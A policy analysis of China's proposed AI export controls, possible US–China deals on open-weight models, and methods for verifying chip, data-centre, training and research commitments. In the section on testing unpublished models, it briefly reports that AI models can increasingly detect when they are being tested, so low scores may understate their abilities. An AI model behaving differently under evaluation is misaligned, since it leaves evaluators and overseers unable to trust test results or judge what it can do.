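If a model had to meet all three thresholds, the draft would cover no Chinese model on the market. If meeting one is enough, it covers at least four and will soon cover many more, since Alibaba has said it plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

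The two numerical thresholds are far apart because Chinese developers build their largest models as mixtures of experts. Only a small part of such a model processes each token, and only that part counts towards training compute. The name of one of the four models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. By the rule of thumb, its training would reach 10²⁶ operations only after about 175 trillion tokens. The parameter threshold covers such models, but a developer could avoid it by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters.

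The top-ten threshold is the vaguest. ChinaTalk reports that it covers overall performance, particular skills, safety, training efficiency and how often people call a model, and that the draft doesn't say whose rankings count. A mediocre but cheap model could qualify because many people use it. Officials would have wide discretion over which models to control.

### What the draft leaves open

The treatment of a covered model depends on how it reaches foreigners. The commerce ministry explained the main cases in answers that ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints:

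| Route abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Weights or research already public | No control |
| New open-weight release | Automatic license |
| Weights handed to a foreign customer | License |
| Model on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic license |
| Online access through a website, app or programming interface | No control |

The ministry says that automatic licenses will let companies export almost as soon as they file. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute says in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) that it is unclear what this means in practice. He thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies.

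These rules would make it easier to give weights to the whole world than to sell them to one known customer. That could suit a government that wants Chinese models to stay popular and wants to know in advance what its companies will publish, but it makes little sense as a way to stop dangerous models from spreading.

The proposed bans are stricter. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), they include AI tools that write and disguise malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, as well as models trained on China's "core data". An automatic license presumably wouldn't let a company publish anything on the banned list. It isn't clear whether the bans would cover a general model that is very good at writing malicious code.

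The exemption for online access matters most to Chinese companies. A developer that keeps its weights in China can sell online access to its model abroad without a license, while one that publishes its weights has to apply for a license that may not be automatic in practice. The draft therefore gives developers slightly more reason to keep their models closed, even though the ministry says it wants to encourage open source.

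One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies. ChinaTalk says that no earlier revision had such a system and that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases. Registration hasn't stopped such releases so far. Within a week, a social media account of the Chinese state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

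The ministries took comments until 15 November. Akin's article, posted on 20 November, still describes the additions as a proposal and the scope of the controls and the registration duty as unsettled. On 16 November, the day after comments closed, Washington issued its rule on rented compute, and China threatened countermeasures. Beijing could easily respond with a stricter final catalogue, since it has already written the draft and would only need to make the licenses less automatic.

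### Restraint before any deal

Some Chinese companies have begun restricting what they release before the rules are final. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Ding and Anderson connect these changes with the government's October proposal. The timing fits, but the proposal isn't the whole explanation. Z.ai had already reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, since customers then have to buy access from it. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, says models will become able to do real harm, first through their cyber abilities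 and later through their biological ones.

Reducing a model's cyber abilities is a weaker form of restraint than withholding its weights. Developers can leave material about attacks out of the training data, which Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, considers a good but imperfect compromise. Someone with the weights can put some of that material back by training the model further. A negotiator would need to know how much skill and compute this retraining takes before offering concessions for the restraint, and would need a way to check what the model could do in the first place.

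### A lever, or restrictions that China wants anyway?

The catalogue is the best evidence that Beijing is building something to bargain with. ChinaTalk describes it as a list of technologies the rest of the world depends on, such as rare-earth and battery-material processing. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms to it after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US business. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, welcomes the new draft as a way for China to gain bargaining chips equal to America's. Beijing has also shown with gallium that it can suspend an export control for a fixed period without repealing it, first for a year and then for another two months, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026).

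But China can't easily use open-weight models as a threat without helping its rivals or hurting itself. When it withholds gallium, American manufacturers suffer and nobody in Washington welcomes it. If it withheld open-weight models, American start-ups would suffer, but some security officials and the companies that sell closed models would be relieved. Beijing could instead threaten to release more models, but that would spread software that could be used against China too.

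The ministry says the draft isn't aimed at any country and cites safety as a reason, particularly the risk that criminals or terrorists could attack important systems. World Journal reports that Chinese officials also worry about what Washington could do with the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, and want China to have its own equivalent. If so, China has reason to treat its best cyber models as strategic assets and keep them at home, whatever Washington offers.

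If Beijing is likely to block dangerous releases anyway, Washington shouldn't concede much for a promise to do so. Suppose a reliable promise that no Chinese company will publish a model above some level of danger is worth 10 to Washington, but Washington sees an 80% chance that Beijing will prevent such releases without a deal. The promise is then worth 2. Beijing faced the same calculation over chip sales, with the roles reversed.

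China may still have something to offer. A company that withholds one flagship model can publish the next, and a ministry can loosen its rules when an election or a trade dispute changes its priorities, so Beijing could offer a longer commitment. It could also offer a common definition of what is too dangerous to publish, or tell Washington which tests a model had passed before its release. On the evidence so far, concern about misuse explains the proposed cyber bans better than a plan to trade them does, though the discretionary top-ten threshold would be more useful to a government that wanted leverage. The final catalogue should help show which motive matters more. Granting licenses automatically for every country would suggest that Beijing mainly wants oversight, while denying them only to Americans would suggest that it wants leverage.

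### Binding American open models too

The two governments could agree that each will test all very large models from its own developers for the same dangerous abilities before anyone publishes the weights. A developer whose model scored above an agreed level could still sell online access to it but couldn't publish the weights. The governments would tell each other which models had passed.

They already have a starting point for deciding which models to test. ChinaTalk notes that the draft's threshold of 10²⁶ operations also appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order and in California's AI law. But the threshold would work only as a trigger for testing, and not for long. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, less than the largest Chinese models have already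 used. The limit on release would therefore have to be based on what a model can do.

Both countries would promise not to publish the weights of models above the dangerous level, but China would give up more. Suppose developers in each country build five such models a year and, without the agreement, would publish the weights of four of the Chinese models and one of the American ones (invented figures). Beijing would probably want something in return for the difference. Washington could offer more chips for running closed models, which would suit Chinese companies well but would also shorten the response window in any later agreement to pause development. It could instead promise not to block Chinese companies from selling online access to their models in the United States, but would have to accept Americans sending their data to Chinese computers.

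American open models make the deal harder for Washington to accept. Shivam describes the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia formed in March 2026 with developers such as Mistral AI, Perplexity and Thinking Machines Lab to build open frontier models. Nvidia also leads an alliance that argues security teams need models they can inspect and run themselves. If the limit applied to these models, Nvidia would lobby against it, since free models increase demand for its chips. If the limit exempted them, Beijing could fairly say that the agreement was about market share.

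Washington also might not be able to enforce its side. In June the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restriction, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. A company can try to comply with such a request if it keeps its model closed, but it can't control who downloads published weights. American export rules generally don't apply to published information, and the Commerce Department removed its control on the export of model weights in November, a month after Beijing proposed one. A binding limit would therefore probably need an act of Congress, and opponents would argue that publishing a model is protected speech.

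Developers elsewhere could still publish what American and Chinese developers had agreed to withhold. Mistral of France and Sarvam of India, both members of Nvidia's coalition, could each attract the users that Chinese companies had given up. Beijing would then regret the deal, and Washington would again face the danger it had made concessions to avoid. The two governments might be able to bring such companies into the agreement, since most of them train on American chips. But France and India would want a say in where the limit was set.

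## Technical studies of verifying chip, power, data and model commitments

Verification, or checking that another party does what it promised, works far better for some AI commitments than for others. Washington could easily notice a forbidden open-weight release, for example, but might miss a secret training run. Two commitments that seem equal can therefore differ greatly in value in a trade.

The table compares seven possible commitments. The times to detection are rough inferences from how each check works, not measurements.

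| Commitment | What an outsider can observe | Means of checking | Likely time to detection | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep chips at declared sites | Factory output, shipments, chips in racks | Factory records, inventories, inspections, location checks | Days with cameras, months with occasional visits | Some chips were never declared |
| Build no large secret data centre | Buildings, cooling equipment, heat, grid load | Satellite images, utility records | Months, often during construction | The site is small or disguised |
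| Run no forbidden training at declared sites | Power use, network traffic, logs | Sensors, repeated runs, inspectors | Days to weeks, once the tools work | The owner fools the tools |
| Leave certain data out of training | Almost nothing | Training records | Unknown, perhaps never | The records are false or incomplete |
| Publish no dangerous weights | The published files | Downloading and testing them | Hours to notice, days to test | Nobody can recall the files |
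| Keep unpublished models below a set ability | Nothing until someone uses the model | Tests, if the developer cooperates | Months or never | The developer hides its best model |
| Do no forbidden research | Publications, hiring | Whistleblowers, interviews, code reviews | Months, years or never | Many experiments need few chips |

### Counting chips

Chips are easier to count than anything else in AI because few factories can make them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories make leading AI chips. Inspectors could record each new chip there and follow it to its data centre. For chips already in use, each government would declare how many it has and where, inspectors would count a random sample, and cameras would show whether any left the building.

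This requires permission to enter sites but no new technology. Scher and Thiergart assume that the major powers would share political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nothing in the US–China talks of 2026 shows political will close to that level.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that a secret factory for frontier chips is unlikely in the next few years. Three companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. This argument applies only partly to Chinese chips, because SMIC makes Huawei's processors without EUV machines. Inspectors who watched only TSMC would miss most of the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so China would have to open SMIC and its memory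 factories to inspection as well.

A chip could also report its location by exchanging messages with servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a round trip of 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. The chip signs each reply with a secret key. But a government that extracted the key could have another computer answer from the declared site while it used the chip somewhere else. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that chips secure enough to prevent this were at least two years away. The Chip Security Act would require some way to track exported chips. However, a location check doesn't show what a chip is computing.

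The biggest gap in verification is undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but around a million would remain untraced, enough for a hundred secret clusters of 10,000 chips each.

### Finding large data centres

A large data centre is hard to hide because it has to get rid of its heat. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can mostly find sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner doesn't try to conceal them. At that size, a data centre needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which are unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

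Smaller sites are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. But the largest of the four drew only 3.2 megawatts, so the test doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts the method stops working. Intelligence agencies with better images may do better than this public program.

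At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 10,000 H100s draw 14 megawatts, somewhat more than the 10 megawatts that Koopmanschap and Barten assume. Fourteen megawatts is a lot for an office building but little for heavy industry. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 megawatts. A cluster on the smelter's grounds would add less than 2% to the electricity bill. National statistics are even less useful for detecting a cluster, because 14 megawatts is about 1/85,000 of China's average electricity use.

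Meter readings from individual sites would reveal more, since AI chips tend to draw power day and night. But many factories also run around the clock, and the local utility would have to hand over its records. Those records wouldn't include power from private gas turbines like those xAI installed in Memphis, though the turbines' exhaust heat might show up in infrared images.

A lower size limit would also give inspectors more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A hundred teams, each checking one site a week, could visit 1,325 sites in about three months but would need almost six years to visit 30,000.

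Sites near the detection limit are big enough to matter. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100s train a 100-billion-parameter model in about two and a half weeks, and 1,000 could do it in under six months. Several small sites could also work together on one training run. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, though they think searching may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter.

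Two further problems make 10,000 an optimistic figure for a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors can't rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner tries to hide the site. Better algorithms will also reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous project, so inspectors will have to find smaller and smaller sites.

### Checking what known chips are doing

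Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways ("layers") to do this, and covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep trustworthy logs of their work | A government may not trust the chipmaker |
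| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters help estimate the total work, and trusted computers repeat part of it | Engineers haven't solved some technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Only a few loyal people may know |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Some people lie well |
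| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The sensors help inspectors account for how a data centre's chips were used. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The owner declares what the chips did, and inspectors repeat a sample of the work to check the declaration. If the declared work accounts for nearly all the chip-hours, too few remain for a secret training run. But if the estimate of the total is uncertain by 10%, the owner could hide 720,000 chip-hours a month, enough to train the 100-billion-parameter model in about six months.

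Each layer is meant to verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. If the layers were independent and each missed half of all violations, three layers would miss one in eight and six would miss one in 64. The layers that rely on people are probably less independent, because a government that picks loyal staff and watches them closely weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

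Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, but they didn't build the system. They relied on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, and published a working paper before formal peer review. They expect cheaters could get around the chip features, network taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

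Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder method that could suit a chip sale. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of updates is about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, whereas a 1,000-token answer is a few kilobytes. The chips could therefore answer users' questions but would be very inefficient at large training runs.

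China might accept chips on these terms, since its companies are short of compute for running models. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. However, they would have to keep watching the cables, and developers might find ways to train with less communication. The limit also wouldn't stop the owner from running AI agents that do research.

### Data, models and research

An outsider can learn almost nothing about training data without the developer's records. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) says that researchers have proposed ways to prove which data a developer used, but that these aren't ready for inspectors. Inspectors would also have to recognise forbidden data. By the earlier estimate, the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic complained about would make up less than 0.2% of a 10-trillion-token training set. If an inspector read 1,000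 random passages from such a set, on average at most about two would come from Claude, and those might not show where they came from.

A developer could let inspectors test an unpublished model without giving them a copy. Some chips have a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved. Inspectors could run their tests there and check that the tested weights match those of the model the developer offers to customers. But this wouldn't show whether the developer has another, stronger model. Scher adds that AI models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

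Research is harder still to monitor. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Eight H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters of that size.

But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would want to test its methods on a big cluster. If inspectors monitor all the big clusters, they can check training code for methods nobody has published. This wouldn't stop small secret experiments, but it would make the results harder to use.

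People may be a better source of evidence than machines. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers have skills relevant to frontier AI, few enough to interview the most important ones. A whistleblower programme could copy the US Securities and Exchange Commission's, which gives informants 10–30% of the fines it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Interviews and whistleblowing will become less effective as AI does more of the research, because fewer people will work on each project.

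Scher lists 28 possible verification methods, some not ready to use, and calls secret data centres the hardest problem. Most of the methods for monitoring chips assume that nearly all chips have already been located under an agreement. Scher is uncertain how easy such restrictions would be to verify overall, which seems fair because many of the checks depend on one another.

### What else inspectors learn

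Inspections that work technically can still be politically unacceptable, because inspectors also see things unrelated to the agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason states seldom limit their weapons. An agreement has to reveal enough to show that each side is complying, but not so much that either side becomes vulnerable.

In their model, one state might secretly arm while another monitors it. If future gains count the same as present ones, the first state has no reason to cheat when:

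(s + d × (1 − s)) × R ≥ s × G − c

Here s is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that monitors catch it if it hasn't succeeded. R is the reward for complying, which the cheater loses once its rival finds out. G is the gain from success and c is the cost of trying.

Suppose s is 0.1, R is 10, c is 1 and G is 60 (invented figures). The monitors then need at least a 44% chance of catching a cheater in each period. Suppose also that inspections with more than a 60% chance of catching a cheater would reveal so many weaknesses that the monitoring state would rather exploit them than keep the deal. A deal is then possible if the chance of detection is between 44% and 60%. If successful cheating were worth 90 instead of 60, the monitors would need a 78% chance, and no deal would be possible. If inspections revealed only whether the other side was complying,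 a deal would be possible no matter how tempting cheating was.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the world wars. The great powers limited their large warships in the 1920s without any inspections, because spies could watch a battleship being built over several years. Limits on air and land forces needed inspectors, whom Britain refused. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". China could have a similar reason to refuse inspectors if it has fewer working chips than its rivals believe.

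A refusal is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Before the 2003 Iraq War, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and security offices, and senior American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons. He had none, but the office that had concealed the old weapons programmes also protected him from assassination.

Negotiators can sometimes solve the problem by asking for less access. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting INF Treaty inspectors visit almost any missile site at any time, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors to have the same right. The final treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, for instance, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the building was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

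*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check compliance, inspectors might ask for chip inventories and network traffic records, which would also show how quickly a country can gather compute and which sites do military work. Even brief summaries could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if the other side combined them with satellite images and job advertisements.

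The two countries would probably worry about different secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for states that keep more information from the public, as China does. American laboratories have more advanced methods, and if inspectors passed these to Chinese developers, China could catch up sooner and the United States would have less time to react to cheating.

Daley thinks fear of spying and doubts about compliance can reinforce each other. A country that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Domestic critics then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI tools could make both sides more nervous because they help analysts both detect cheating and extract more secrets from the same records.

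Daley's partial solution is to design checks that reveal only whether a country has complied, and to let that country verify what the checks disclosed. Researchers have shown how to reduce leaks in a few limited tasks, but not in a system that a hostile government is trying to exploit.

### Telling military from civilian AI

The same data centre can run a chatbot and plan drone attacks. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how such overlaps affected efforts to limit 24 military technologies. It considers how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and economies use the technology. Inspectors need close access when the uses look alike, but that access exposes many other secrets when the technology is widely used.

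Technologies with both problems fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a dead zone. They place five technologies there, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement that covers any of the five, and it had major problems with verification. In the late 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, but the Soviet side wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one.

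A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside. But nuclear technology is fairly separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so countries can let inspectors in without exposing much else.

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges", because military and civilian systems will look alike and AI will be in everything. This is persuasive for a ban on military AI, but less so for a limit on compute. A cap on the size of training runs applies to civilian and military models alike, so inspectors don't need to tell them apart. They still need access to data centres, so secrecy remains a problem. Daley accordingly ranks large AI clusters as harder to see than missile silos but easier to see than biotechnology.

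Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what countries do with AI instead of what they possess. After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent described one such limit, an understanding that humans should remain involved in military decisions. It requires no laboratory inspections, but a rival might discover a violation only after an attack.

### When only one promise can be counted

If the United States sells chips to China in return for minerals, each side can count what arrives. If China instead promises not to train certain models, it can still count the chips, but the United States has no shipment to count. The United States is then more exposed, because it can deliver in full without knowing whether China has kept its promise.

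China would be more exposed if it shipped minerals in return for an American promise about secret research. But American promises may be somewhat easier to check from outside, because journalists, courts and employees who change jobs reveal a lot about American companies. If both sides agreed to limit research, China would therefore probably know more about American compliance than the United States would know about Chinese compliance.

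A party also loses when its promises are hard to verify. Suppose Washington would license 100,000 chips in return for a Chinese restriction that it could verify perfectly. If it couldn't verify the restriction and saw only a 60% chance that China would comply, it should offer no more than about 60,000. A Chinese government that intended to comply would lose 40,000 chips because it couldn't prove its honesty. It would have a reason to admit inspectors if the secrets they might learn were worth less than the extra chips.

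Delivering the chips in stages helps only if Washington discovers cheating quickly. Suppose it promises a million chips in ten quarterly shipments, and China starts breaking its promise on the day of the first one:

| Washington discovers the violation | Chips already delivered |
|---|---|
| After 1 month | 100,000 |
| After 11 months | 400,000 |
| Never | 1,000,000 |

Staging would therefore work well for a promise not to publish weights and poorly for a promise about research. Longer gaps between shipments would give inspectors more time, but China would receive older chips and might offer less for them. Slow inspection is also dangerous, because inspectors who visit every three months could arrive after a two-and-a-half-week training run has ended. Daley points out that if a government discovers a forbidden model after its developer has trained and copied it, the government learns what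 happened but gets no warning.

The two sides could also limit a commitment to what inspectors can check. China might agree to keep the chips from one sale in a single data centre with cameras and slow outside connections, but accept no limits on its other sites. Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some bans on selling to whole countries. Washington would learn whether China was misusing the exported chips, but China could still train a forbidden model on Huawei chips.

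Vaynman and Volpe mention that ending inspections after a fixed period, as the INF Treaty did, could also make them more acceptable. That was reasonable for missiles because the two sides had destroyed them and could watch for new ones with their own intelligence. AI chips would still be there when the inspectors left, so their owner could start a forbidden training run the next day.
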